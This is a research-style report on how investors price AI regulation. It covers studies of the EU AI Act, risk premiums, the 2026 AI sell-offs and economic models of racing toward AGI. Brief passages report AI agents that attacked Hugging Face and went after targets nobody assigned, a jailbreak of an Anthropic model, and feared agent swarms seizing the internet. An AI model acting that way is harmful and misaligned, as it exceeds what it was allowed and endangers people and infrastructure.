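Some companies may be better prepared for a rule than their rivals. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (Chen, Wang and Zhou, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines how investors reacted when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Companies that combined a strong EU presence with fast hiring of AI staff earned higher returns around the announcement.

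Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to "jurisdictional capital", experience with EU regulation that helps a company cope with a new EU rule. Two other findings support this explanation. The effect was stronger for companies that had dealt with similar compliance duties before, and company size, foreign business and lobbying could not account for it. Later sales also fit the explanation, since companies with a strong EU presence and growing AI staff came to earn a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors were less established there.

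This doesn't show that the AI Act raised any company's value. The same pattern would appear if the proposal hurt every company that worked on AI but hurt experienced companies least. A draft of the proposal also leaked to the press about a week before the official announcement, so some investors had probably reacted already.

The 2021 proposal also had little to do with frontier AI. The Commission aimed it at "high-risk" uses of AI, according to a summary by Stanford HAI, a university research institute. Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the Act, estimated that 80 to 90% of AI activities would fall outside it, according to Jedidiah Bracy, who covered the negotiations for an association of privacy professionals. Lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models later, so investors in 2021 were reacting to a narrower proposal than the final Act.

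*Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) covers 526 announcements about AI that large European companies made between 2015 and 2024. Their shares had an average abnormal return of −0.176% over three days. Shares did less badly when the announcement named a specific technology or a specialist partner. References to EU rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference.

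Investors may still care about the Act. Each announcement gave them news about one company's plans, but they usually knew about the Act already. Companies also choose when to mention regulation, and may do so mainly when they have something reassuring to report. The effect of one phrase in an announcement would also be very hard to detect, because the whole announcement barely moves the share price. Kurter and Bhatti studied 138 announcements of AI investments by large British companies and found an average gain of 0.114% on the day, too small to distinguish from zero.

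### Do investors demand a premium for regulatory risk?

To test whether the threat of regulation adds to the risk premium, researchers sort shares by their exposure to that risk and check whether the most exposed earn more over many months than standard risk models predict. If they do, investors may be demanding a higher return for holding them, and economists call the risk "priced". An event study isn't designed to measure this effect.

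Kris Shen compared the returns of American shares from 2009 to 2024 by their companies' exposure to AI. When companies were weighted by size, the most exposed tenth returned between 0.67 and 0.99 percentage points a month more than the least exposed tenth, after adjustment for standard risks. When all companies were weighted equally, the most exposed tenth returned less. Shen interprets this as investors demanding higher returns from large AI companies because they have the most to lose from regulation, while smaller companies mainly offer a chance to profit from AI.

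Large AI companies may have had high returns simply because they did better than investors had expected. Shen therefore tried to measure what investors expected in advance. Option prices implied a premium of 0.45 to 0.73 percentage points a month for the largest American companies. Estimates that combine share prices with earnings forecasts were mixed, and most premiums were no longer significant in a test designed to allow for overlooked risks. Even a solid premium would not show that regulation caused it, because investors in AI companies face many other risks.

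In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), Yanhui Shen tried to separate these risks using news coverage. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained both a term for AI and a word such as "risk", "threat" or "uncertainty". A computer program grouped the articles by topic, and Shen matched the topics to seven categories of AI risk from a published catalogue. Four categories received enough coverage to test: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then measured how strongly each share's price tended to move with unexpected changes in coverage of each category.

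Only misinformation was priced. After adjustment for standard risks, the fifth of shares that moved most closely with news about misinformation earned 0.49 to 0.57 percentage points a month more than the fifth that moved least with it, or about 6 to 7 percentage points a year.

The score labelled "misinformation" comes from a single topic that covers elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. Coverage peaked when the EU developed and passed its AI Act, when the White House issued its executive order and when technology companies made voluntary safety pledges. Shen therefore reads the result as evidence that investors value clear policy. In standard theory, investors demand a higher return for shares that do badly in bad times. These shares did well when there was a lot of policy news and earned more on average, which suggests that policy news was heavy in good times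 and light in bad ones.

If that is right, regulation could raise company values by ending uncertainty. Lowering the required return from 10% to 9.5% would make the invented company from the previous section worth 20% more. But the evidence for Shen's reading is indirect. The measure counts how much the newspaper wrote about AI policy, regardless of whether the news was good or bad for companies, so a strict new law and its repeal could both raise it. Every article also had to contain a word for risk or uncertainty, so it is a little odd to treat more articles as a sign of more certainty.

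The link between individual shares and the news was also unstable. In the month after Shen sorted the shares, the difference in sensitivity between the top and bottom fifths shrank to about a twentieth of its original size, so much of the original difference was probably noise. The premium is still positive and significant in all 30 versions of Shen's main regression, so it is unlikely to depend on one arbitrary choice, but it is less certain what investors are being rewarded for.

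The study doesn't show whether investors care about AI systems escaping control. The catalogue has a category for failures of AI safety, but the matching method assigned none of the newspaper's topics to it, so Shen could not test that category.

### Rules that could stop a frontier model

None of these researchers studied a rule that could stop a developer from training a frontier model. Italy's ban came closest, but it only stopped people in Italy from using a finished product. OpenAI could keep training models and selling elsewhere.

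The researchers also had no share prices for OpenAI and Anthropic, which such a rule would hit hardest. Most companies in the studies use AI or talk about it, and few build frontier models. A bank whose managers constantly mention AI can count as highly exposed in Kris Shen's data, although a limit on training might hardly affect it. Even at a listed developer such as Alphabet, frontier AI is one part of the business. If it made up a tenth of the company's value and a rule destroyed a fifth of that, the share price would fall by 2%.

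SB 1047, the California bill on model shutdowns that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would make a more relevant test. The veto removed the threat at a known time, so shares of the companies the bill would have covered should have risen.

The rise could still be too small to see. If investors thought the bill had a 40% chance of becoming law and would cost Alphabet 2% of its value, the veto should have lifted its share price by about 0.8%, less than it often moves on an ordinary day. Adding Meta and Microsoft would help only a little, because the three shares tend to move together. Finding no reaction to the veto would therefore be consistent with either a harmless bill or one that would have cost these companies tens of billions of dollars.

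Anthropic's listing will eventually make better tests possible, since almost all of the company's value depends on frontier AI. A study with Kris Shen's design needs 250 days of earlier prices plus a 25-day gap, so it could not include Anthropic until about the end of 2027. Researchers could use a shorter window, but the beta would be less reliable. For now, there is only rougher evidence of how investors respond to the threat of much stronger rules, such as the market falls of September and November 2026.

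## The AI share sell-offs of 2026

Four times in 2026, investors learned that someone might slow frontier AI down. In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, but AI shares held up well. In September Amodei called for slower progress across the industry, two rival chief executives agreed with him, and AI shares plunged. They plunged again in early November, when Democrats won control of Congress, some of them after campaigning against data centres. At the end of that month Anthropic delayed its next training run, and its share price jumped on the day it announced the delay.

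Each episode has a single date and coincided with plenty of other news, so none can give an estimate as reliable as an event study of many companies. Comparing different types of company helps show whether investors expected frontier AI to slow. If they did, chip makers' shares should fall most, hyperscalers' shares should fall less, and shares in software firms that better AI might replace should rise. Higher oil prices or interest rates would not normally produce this pattern.

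### June: one developer loses its best models

On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and on Mythos, the more powerful model behind it. Finance News Network reports that Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House. The order barred foreign nationals from using the technology and gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disputed the weakness but withdrew the models, and they returned on 1 July. Amazon is a large shareholder in Anthropic and had a lot to lose if the company's value fell.

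This is the only one of the four episodes in which a government used a binding power over a frontier model, and it had the least visible effect on share prices. Finance News Network describes another strong session for AI shares at the time, with SpaceX surging after its stock market debut. Enthusiasm for the new listing is the simpler explanation for that surge, but SpaceX owns xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, so it may also have gained a little from Anthropic's trouble.

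Anthropic, the company that the order hit, had no share price in June, so nobody could observe its loss. Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in it, but both are so large that the ordinary daily movement of their shares would have hidden the loss.

AI shares didn't rally when the restriction ended either. Chip shares fell about 6% on the morning of 14 September, and Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) called it their worst day since 1 July. They must therefore have fallen at least that far on 1 July, the day Anthropic's models came back. Lifting a restriction on a developer is an unlikely reason to sell chip shares, so something else moved the market that day, and it would have outweighed any relief about Anthropic.

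An order aimed at one developer also leaves demand for chips roughly unchanged, because customers can switch to a rival whose models run on similar hardware. The order turned out to be short, and investors may have expected that. The calm in June is therefore weak evidence of how investors would react to a lasting rule that binds every developer.

### September: the heads of the labs ask for a slowdown

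Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on Saturday 12 September, argued that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had gone after targets nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

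He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so it needs government support.
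3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking whether anyone is keeping to it.

Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a later passage in which he says laws take time, so companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. He also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China so that a slowdown would not end the United States' lead.

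Elon Musk and Sam Altman both said they agreed. Altman added that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027.

AI shares fell around the world on Monday 14 September. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip shares, closed 5.9% lower, according to 經濟通's (2026) Hong Kong market report, *《國金頭條》美股三大指數跌，AI「減速」憂慮拖累晶片股下跌，10年期美債息一度升穿5厘*. Nvidia lost 3.4%, AMD 4.4% and the memory-chip maker Micron 5.3%. Amazon lost 1.3%, but Alphabet gained 3.2%, Meta 2.7% and Microsoft almost 2%. The S&P 500 fell only 0.5%. More of its shares rose than fell, according to Choe's (2026) Associated Press report, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. Some of the biggest gains were at software companies that investors had been selling for fear of AI competitors, including Adobe (5.3%), Intuit (5.5%) and Autodesk (7.8%).

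Other reports from that day give different figures for the same shares, mostly because journalists wrote them at different hours. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* reports Meta down more than 1.4% in early trading, while Reuters reports it up about 2% at 9:45 a.m. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that communication services, the sector that includes Meta and Alphabet, closed up 2.79%, which is consistent with a gain for Meta. Vedomosti's *Почему призыв затормозить ИИ привел к распродажам сектора* lists Nvidia as almost unchanged at $218.29, but that was Friday's closing price. Nvidia closed at $210.96 on Monday, according to HK01's *美股｜道指收市跌152點 納指挫0.56% Nvidia跌逾3.3%*.

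In the Fortune article *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, offered an explanation for the split. If AI keeps improving fast, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres. If progress slows, they can stop building and earn money from what they already own. Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell, leaving them with more cash. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged. Nvidia has no such protection, because its customers' spending cuts would reduce its revenue.

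The analyst Dan Ives instead attributed Meta's gain to the time that it and other developers would have to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. His explanation depends on a slowdown that binds only some companies, while Luria's works best if all of them slow down. The closing prices fit both accounts, but neither explains why Amazon, which spends as heavily on data centres as the others, lost value. One possible reason is Amazon's large delivery business, which makes it more sensitive to the price of oil. Its stake in Anthropic is not an obvious reason, because Alphabet also has one and gained more than any other hyperscaler.

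Investors had other worries that day. An attack had closed a Saudi pipeline, and oil came close to $110 a barrel. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which affects borrowing costs throughout the economy, touched 5% for the first time in almost three years. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates that Wednesday.

These problems were serious, but most began before Monday. According to Choe's figures, oil finished the day only 1% higher, and the bond yield rose from 4.96% on Friday to 4.98%. Traders already put the chance of a rate rise at almost 90%, so share prices should already have reflected most of its effect. Higher rates also usually hurt software companies, yet their shares rose. These problems may still have made the fall worse. Companies had borrowed heavily to build data centres, and Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank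 Swissquote, asked who would pay for them if demand grew more slowly than planned.

Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors, fell 10.7% in Tokyo. Part of the fall was probably due to the delay in OpenAI's listing, which meant SoftBank would have to wait longer before it could turn its stake into cash. Altman gave safety as his reason for the delay, but a company's decision about when to sell shares isn't regulation.

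The slowdown news therefore explains most of the gap between chip makers and other companies. It is less clear whether investors expected a law. Trump dismissed the warnings on Sunday and said on Monday that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A federal law over his objection looked no more likely on Monday than on Friday. The sceptics journalists quoted mostly doubted that companies would slow down voluntarily. Luria pointed out that no lab had announced a moratorium on training, and Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine firms stepping back while their rivals pushed ahead. The investor Michael Burry thought the warnings were cover for slowing growth.

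So expected regulation probably explains only a small part of the September fall. The fall is still useful evidence about what regulation would do, because a binding limit on frontier AI would hurt many of the same companies as a voluntary one. Under the rule that a price moves by the change in probability times the loss, the day's price changes show which companies investors think have the most to lose. They don't show how large the loss would be, because nobody knows how much likelier a slowdown seemed on Monday than on Friday.

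The split narrowed the next day. Chip shares rose 0.4% on Tuesday, while Microsoft lost 1.6% and Alphabet 1.3% (정, 2026, *미국 증시, 기술주 약세에 일제 하락 마감…반도체 지수는 소폭 상승*). Those losses erased most of Microsoft's gain from Monday and over a third of Alphabet's. A week later the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, closed at a record for the second day running. The Business Times' *US stocks* links the rise in chip shares to the success of Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. Investors may therefore still have been worried about a slowdown, but they evidently didn't think one was likely enough to keep them out of AI shares.

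### November: the new Congress

Democrats won control of Congress on Tuesday 3 November. On Wednesday the S&P 500 had its biggest daily gain in three months. On Thursday it lost 4.4%, or about $3 trillion, and the Nasdaq lost 5.5%, its biggest daily drop since April 2025. *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, attributes the fall to fears of tougher AI regulation.

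Chip makers again did worst among large companies. The semiconductor index fell more than 12%, Nvidia 9.3%, Broadcom 10% and Micron 17%. Applied Digital and IREN, which build and run data centres, lost more than 14%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, almost 10%. GE Vernova, a maker of power equipment, fell 7.5%. This time the hyperscalers fell too, Meta by 4% and Amazon and Alphabet by 2.2% each.

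Those last figures are misleading because the whole market dropped so far. The table subtracts the S&P 500's change from each closing move. This adjustment is cruder than an event study's, but it is enough to compare the two days.

| Move compared with the S&P 500, in percentage points | 14 September | 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Chip index | −5.4 | about −8 |
| Nvidia | −2.9 | −4.9 |
| Micron | −4.8 | −12.6 |
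| Amazon | −0.8 | +2.2 |
| Meta | +3.2 | +0.4 |
| Alphabet | +3.7 | +2.2 |

Compared with the market, Alphabet gained on both days and the chip makers lost on both, so the pattern that Luria described in September appeared again in November, though a little less clearly. Big, profitable companies often hold up better than others in a panic, whatever caused it.

### Data-centre limits and safety rules

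"AI regulation" covered two very different ideas after the election, and a *Financial Times* story carried by The Irish Times includes an example of each. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wanted a full pause in frontier development because technology was advancing faster than safety. Annie Andrews, the incoming senator from South Carolina, proposed a two-year ban on building data centres to protect communities from rich and powerful companies.

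El-Sayed's pause would restrict what developers may train, but companies could keep building data centres to run their existing models. Under Andrews's construction ban, developers could still train any model in existing data centres, and they might shift some of them from serving customers to training. Building could also continue in other countries. The ban could eventually slow frontier AI by making computing power scarce, but it gives no official the power to hold back a dangerous model. It therefore isn't binding strong regulation as defined at the start, even though it could cost some companies more.

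The costs would fall on different companies too. A construction ban would first hurt chip makers, builders and suppliers of power equipment, while a pause in frontier development would hurt the developers. Under a ban, owners of existing data centres would lose growth but could charge more for scarce computing power.

Investors seem to have worried mostly about construction. Melissa Brown of the investment software firm SimCorp said that some newly elected members of Congress and governors wanted to slow the building of AI infrastructure. Charles-Henry Monchau of the Swiss bank SYZ said investors feared that AI capital spending had peaked. Neither mentioned tests, licences or limits on models. Limits on data centres were also more likely than limits on models, since state and local governments can refuse permission to build without federal approval. Until January 2029, a federal pause in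 frontier development would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

The list of losers doesn't show whether investors feared a limit on model development or a limit on construction. Chip makers and GE Vernova also fell in September, when the main AI news was a call to slow model development. Either limit could make investors fear that customers will buy less equipment from these companies. The share price of a pure frontier developer would have been a better guide, but Anthropic's listing was still two weeks away. A pause threatens such a developer's main business, while a construction ban threatens only its supply of computing power.

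SpaceX is a poor substitute. It fell 9.1%, but Musk had spent almost half a billion dollars backing Republican candidates, so a Democratic victory could hurt his companies for reasons other than AI regulation. Tesla, his car maker, fell further, by 10.8%, although it does not train frontier models for sale.

### How much of the $3 trillion was about regulation?

Shares rose on Wednesday, when investors already knew that the Democrats had done well, which is evidence against blaming the whole of Thursday's fall on the election. Some analysts reasoned that a divided government would make fewer sudden changes to the law. Investors may have taken a day to look at what the winners had promised on data centres. But if the election explains the fall, its effect should also include Wednesday's rise, and shareholders lost less than $3 trillion over the two days combined.

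Other news came out on Thursday. Qualcomm, which fell 9.5%, had sold fewer smartphone chips than analysts expected. Two Federal Reserve officials hinted at further rate rises.

Forced selling probably made the fall larger. Hedge funds often buy shares with borrowed money, so when prices drop quickly they have to sell to limit their losses, even if they think the shares are worth more. One fund manager told the *Financial Times* that this appeared to be happening, and the chief executive of a New York brokerage said that people who normally look for bargains were staying in cash. About 26.9 billion shares changed hands that day, about 50% more than the recent average. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, told Reuters he thought the moves were "outsized".

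A rough calculation suggests that the prospect of regulation is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The S&P 500 fell 4.4%, which cost $3 trillion, so its companies were worth about $69 trillion on Wednesday. A generous guess, given Trump's veto, is that the election raised the chance of strict national limits on AI by 20 percentage points. For that to explain the whole loss, investors would have to believe that the limits would cost these companies $15 trillion, or more than a fifth of their combined value. Most of the 500 companies neither build AI nor supply it. Limits on AI could hurt them indirectly, because spending on data centres had been holding up the American economy, but a loss that large is hard to believe.

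The same guess gives a more reasonable answer for Nvidia. A 9.3% fall would mean that strict limits would cut the company's value by a little under half. A loss of that size is possible, since the hypothetical chip maker discussed earlier lost 60% of its sales when its customers stopped expanding. Expected limits on AI, most of which were limits on buildings, could therefore explain much of the fall in chip shares but probably only a modest part of the wider market's fall.

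Unlike in September, prices did not bounce back within days. By the end of the month the S&P 500 had entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak, and the Nasdaq had lost all its gains for the year, according to a headline on Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The S&P 500 recovered to around 7,409 in early December (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain*, 2026), still almost 4% below its level on the day after the election. The longer slump doesn't prove that investors were right to fear regulation, because Nvidia's chief executive resigned in the same month and the company's losses after that were large enough to pull down the whole index.

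### Anthropic delays its next model

On Monday 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five elements for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, adds that Amodei wanted the law to block the training or release of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements.

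Investors learned on the same day that the company's next model would come later than planned and that its chief executive was asking for strong, binding regulation. Its share price rose 15.9%, to $106.45.

Anthropic's shares had already been climbing before the announcement. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) reports that they fell 26.5% in four trading days after their debut. On Friday 27 November they gained 11% while the Nasdaq rose 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

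Anthropic's shares were up almost 9% within twenty minutes of the opening on Monday. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) attributed the early gain to rumours of strong revenue and a forecast by the analyst Jeff Pu. He expected Anthropic's annualized revenue to grow about 10% in November, from $81 billion at the end of October. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists that forecast and Anthropic's entry into the MSCI indices as good news for the shares, and the training delay as bad news.

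The rest of the market explains little of the jump. The Nasdaq gained 1.45% that day, so even if Anthropic usually moved three times as much as the index, its expected gain would have been about 4%. That leaves more than 11 points to other causes. But the share had recently lost a quarter of its value in four days and then gained 11% in one. If a six-week delay costs about 1% of the company's value, as the formula for postponed cash suggests, nobody could detect that loss, or a gain of the same size, among such large moves.

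Chip makers' shares, which are a better hint of how investors read the news, also rose on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). In September, they had fallen sharply because of a call for everyone to slow down. Investors apparently did not expect other developers to follow Anthropic's example, or Congress to make them.

Anthropic kept rising and closed at $121.04 on Thursday 3 December, 31.7% above its price on the Friday before the announcement, while the S&P 500 gained 1.5%. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Surged This Week* (2026) credits new research on encryption and favourable reports from Wall Street analysts.

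Expected regulation can explain little of this. Anthropic chose the delay itself. Its chief executive, who wrote the essay, had been asking for such laws for months, so investors who bought the share at its debut eleven days earlier already knew what he wanted from Congress. The essay did not make Trump any more likely to sign such a law.

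## When a rule that binds all rivals can raise company value

In theory, a binding rule could make AI companies worth more by ending a race that endangers all of them or by keeping new competitors out.

### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms are racing to build a powerful AI system worth 100 to the winner. If both go fast, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that leaves them with nothing. Otherwise each is equally likely to win, so each expects 60% of 50, or 30. If both are careful, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and each expects 45. If only one goes fast, the chance of catastrophe is 25%. The fast firm wins 80% of the time when there is no catastrophe, so it expects 60 and the careful firm expects 15.

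| What a firm expects | Rival goes fast | Rival is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Firm goes fast | 30 | 60 |
| Firm is careful | 15 | 45 |

Going fast is better for each firm whatever the other does, so both go fast and each has an expected value of 30. Both firms would prefer that they both be careful, which would give each an expected value of 45. A promise to be careful doesn't help, because either firm could gain 15 by breaking it. A law that forces both to be careful raises each firm's expected value by half and the chance of survival from 60% to 90%.

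In 2016, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published an early model of races like this, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. The model also assumes that a disaster leaves every firm with nothing, and that each firm's cuts to safety encourage its rivals to cut theirs.

The increase in value depends on what investors believe and on whom the rule covers. The table shows what one of the two firms is worth with and without the rule, using a discount rate of 10% a year for delays.

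| Situation | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Investors count catastrophe | 30 | 45 |
| They count it, and care delays the prize by two years | 30 | 37 |
| Investors ignore catastrophe | 50 | 50 |
| They ignore it, and care delays the prize by two years | 50 | 41 |
| They count it, but the rival escapes the rule | 30 | 15 |

Investors who ignore catastrophe see an even chance of winning 100 with or without the rule, so the share price doesn't move even though the rule makes everyone safer. If taking more care also delays revenue, these investors see only the delay, and the firm loses 17% of its value. Investors who count catastrophe would lose nothing from the rule unless it delayed revenue by more than about four years.

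If the rival escapes the rule, perhaps because it is in another country, the careful firm loses half its value and the rival's value doubles. The chance of survival still rises from 60% to 75%. The two firms together are worth 75 instead of 60, so an investor with equal stakes in both would gain, but one who owned shares only in the careful firm would lose.

Chip makers don't share in the prize, so ending the race could reduce their sales and give them little in return. That fits the market's reaction in September, when chip makers lost value while some of their largest customers gained.

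### Racing for a prize of negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or beat humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. The model allows the number of firms to vary. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes an existential catastrophe ("doom") less likely but slows the firm down.

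Adding firms makes the race more dangerous even if the industry's total resources stay the same, because each firm spends a larger share of its own on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom.

When more than a critical number of firms compete, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

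An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, doom costs every firm 100, and the first AGI has a 60% chance of causing doom. The winner expects 40 − 60, or −20, while a firm that drops out and lets its rival win expects −60. If two firms are evenly matched, each expects −40 from racing, which is better than dropping out. A rule that stopped both would raise each firm's expected value from −40 to 0.

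So the number of firms affects which rules shareholders should want. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, AGI is worth having and shareholders would want a safer race, but if there are more, they could gain even from a halt.

Limits on computing power have mixed effects. In this model, giving each firm fewer resources always delays AGI. It also makes AGI safer when there are many firms, but makes doom more likely when there are few. A plausible reason is that firms with something worth protecting spend part of any extra resources on safety, so a cap reduces spending on safety as well as speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The economists also see a possible role for a cautious public AI project, which could lead private firms to slow down too.

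A regulator applying this to the real industry would need to know whether AGI currently has positive expected value for the firms. That depends on the chance of doom, which is disputed.

### Does a bigger catastrophe deter anyone?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that two players are enough for a race with a negative expected value. He has both countries and companies in mind. Let *p* be the chance that AGI is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player and *I* the cost of deploying AGI. If the winner takes everything, the players expect:

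leader: *p* × prize − (1 − *p*) × *D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *p*) × *D*

The catastrophe term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so the choice between them depends only on the prize and the cost of deployment.

Suppose *p* is 80%, *D* is 200 and *I* is 10. A player will deploy AGI first if the prize is worth more than 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the catastrophe does twice as much damage (*D* = 400), the upper threshold rises to 112.5 but the lower one stays at 12.5, so the region widens and no player is deterred.

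This result depends on the assumption that a player who waits faces the same danger as one who deploys. In the two-firm race at the start of this section, by contrast, a firm that chooses to be careful lowers the chance of catastrophe by 15 percentage points. If a catastrophe also cost each firm more than 100, both would choose to be careful without any rule. The disagreement is therefore about whether a developer that waits makes the world safer, or only lets a rival take the same risk.

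One of Tan's two proposed remedies is to make developers post a deposit, which they forfeit if they deploy AGI without an independent safety certificate. To match the full social cost, the deposit would have to be twice *D*, which Tan concedes is impossible for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still help, but it would tie up capital and so lower the company's value.

The other remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the follower would need to get about 44% of it for players to wait as long as society would want. Sharing may cost shareholders less than it seems, because in an even race each firm has only a 50% chance of winning anyway. If the two firms in the first example had to split the prize equally, a firm that went fast against a careful rival would expect 37.5 instead of 60, so it would do better to be careful and expect 45.

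### When firms might slow down by themselves

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use the exchange to introduce a different kind of race, in which each firm wants to stop if its rival stops.

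The first example becomes such a race if the danger is greater. Suppose one fast firm creates a 45% chance of catastrophe and two create a 60% chance. Going fast against a careful rival is now worth 44, less than the 45 from being careful. Against a fast rival, a firm still does better by going fast, since it expects 20 instead of 11. Neither firm wants to cheat if the other is careful, but each needs to know that the other is.

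Fudenberg and Koh find that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. Neither firm stops if each thinks the other is likely to be reckless.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper by the same economists, allows firms to pause and start again. It assumes that danger arises when AI capabilities get ahead of safety research. Firms race when the danger is low, hold back even without a rule when it is high, and may do either in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most advanced models for a while.

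These results suggest that disclosure, the mildest kind of rule, could achieve some of what a speed limit would when the danger is high. Tan is less hopeful because he thinks monitoring would calm the early part of a race but could set off a sprint near the end, when a firm that is behind learns that its rival has almost won.

According to the second paper, two equally advanced firms are better off keeping pace with safety research than racing if the yearly hazard from racing (the chance of catastrophe in a year if it has not happened yet) is larger than the yearly profit growth they give up. The invented company with 7% growth lost a quarter of its value when a rule cut its growth to 6%. If the same rule also reduced the yearly hazard by more than one percentage point, the company would be worth more with the rule than without it to investors who counted that hazard.

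### What a common speed limit could be worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule could slow a race among three labs. The race begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs put half their computing power into making models more capable and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the labs as a group cuts that share to 0.06%, lengthens the race to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

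A racing lab accepts an extra month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) by at least 8.3 percentage points. For the three labs as a group, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough. The thresholds differ so much because a lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, while a lead over its rivals improves its own chance of winning.

Gan's formula for the labs' joint payoff multiplies the chance of survival by a discount for waiting, at 3% a year. By that formula, the common rule more than triples the labs' combined value. Investors who ignored the risk of catastrophe would count only the extra 51 months of waiting. They would value the labs 12% lower, or about a third lower if they required a 10% return.

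These figures come from a scenario. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries a 25% chance of catastrophe, which the common rule lowers to 3.8%. The labs' joint value then rises by only about 19%, and at a discount rate of 10% the same rule would add almost nothing.

The common rule cannot lower the labs' joint value in this model, because Gan defines it as the speed that maximises that value. A legislature could choose a slower speed to protect the public, at the shareholders' expense. The formula also leaves out the labs' sales during development. Under the rule, the labs would have about twice as much computing power for serving customers but would be selling older models.

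One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds every lab. If a single lab slows to the best common speed, its rivals cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. Gan concludes that the White House accord would not slow the race either, since it leaves every company free to choose its speed. Companies that agreed on a speed limit among themselves might break competition law, which is one reason for a government to set it.

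### Rules that keep competitors out

A rule can also raise the value of established companies by making it harder to compete with them. Suppose an approval process costs every developer $50 million a year. That is about 0.06% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of October, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up with $200 million in annual sales. If the cost keeps start-ups out of the market, established developers can charge more or keep growing for longer, and even a tiny rise in growth would offset the cost of compliance.

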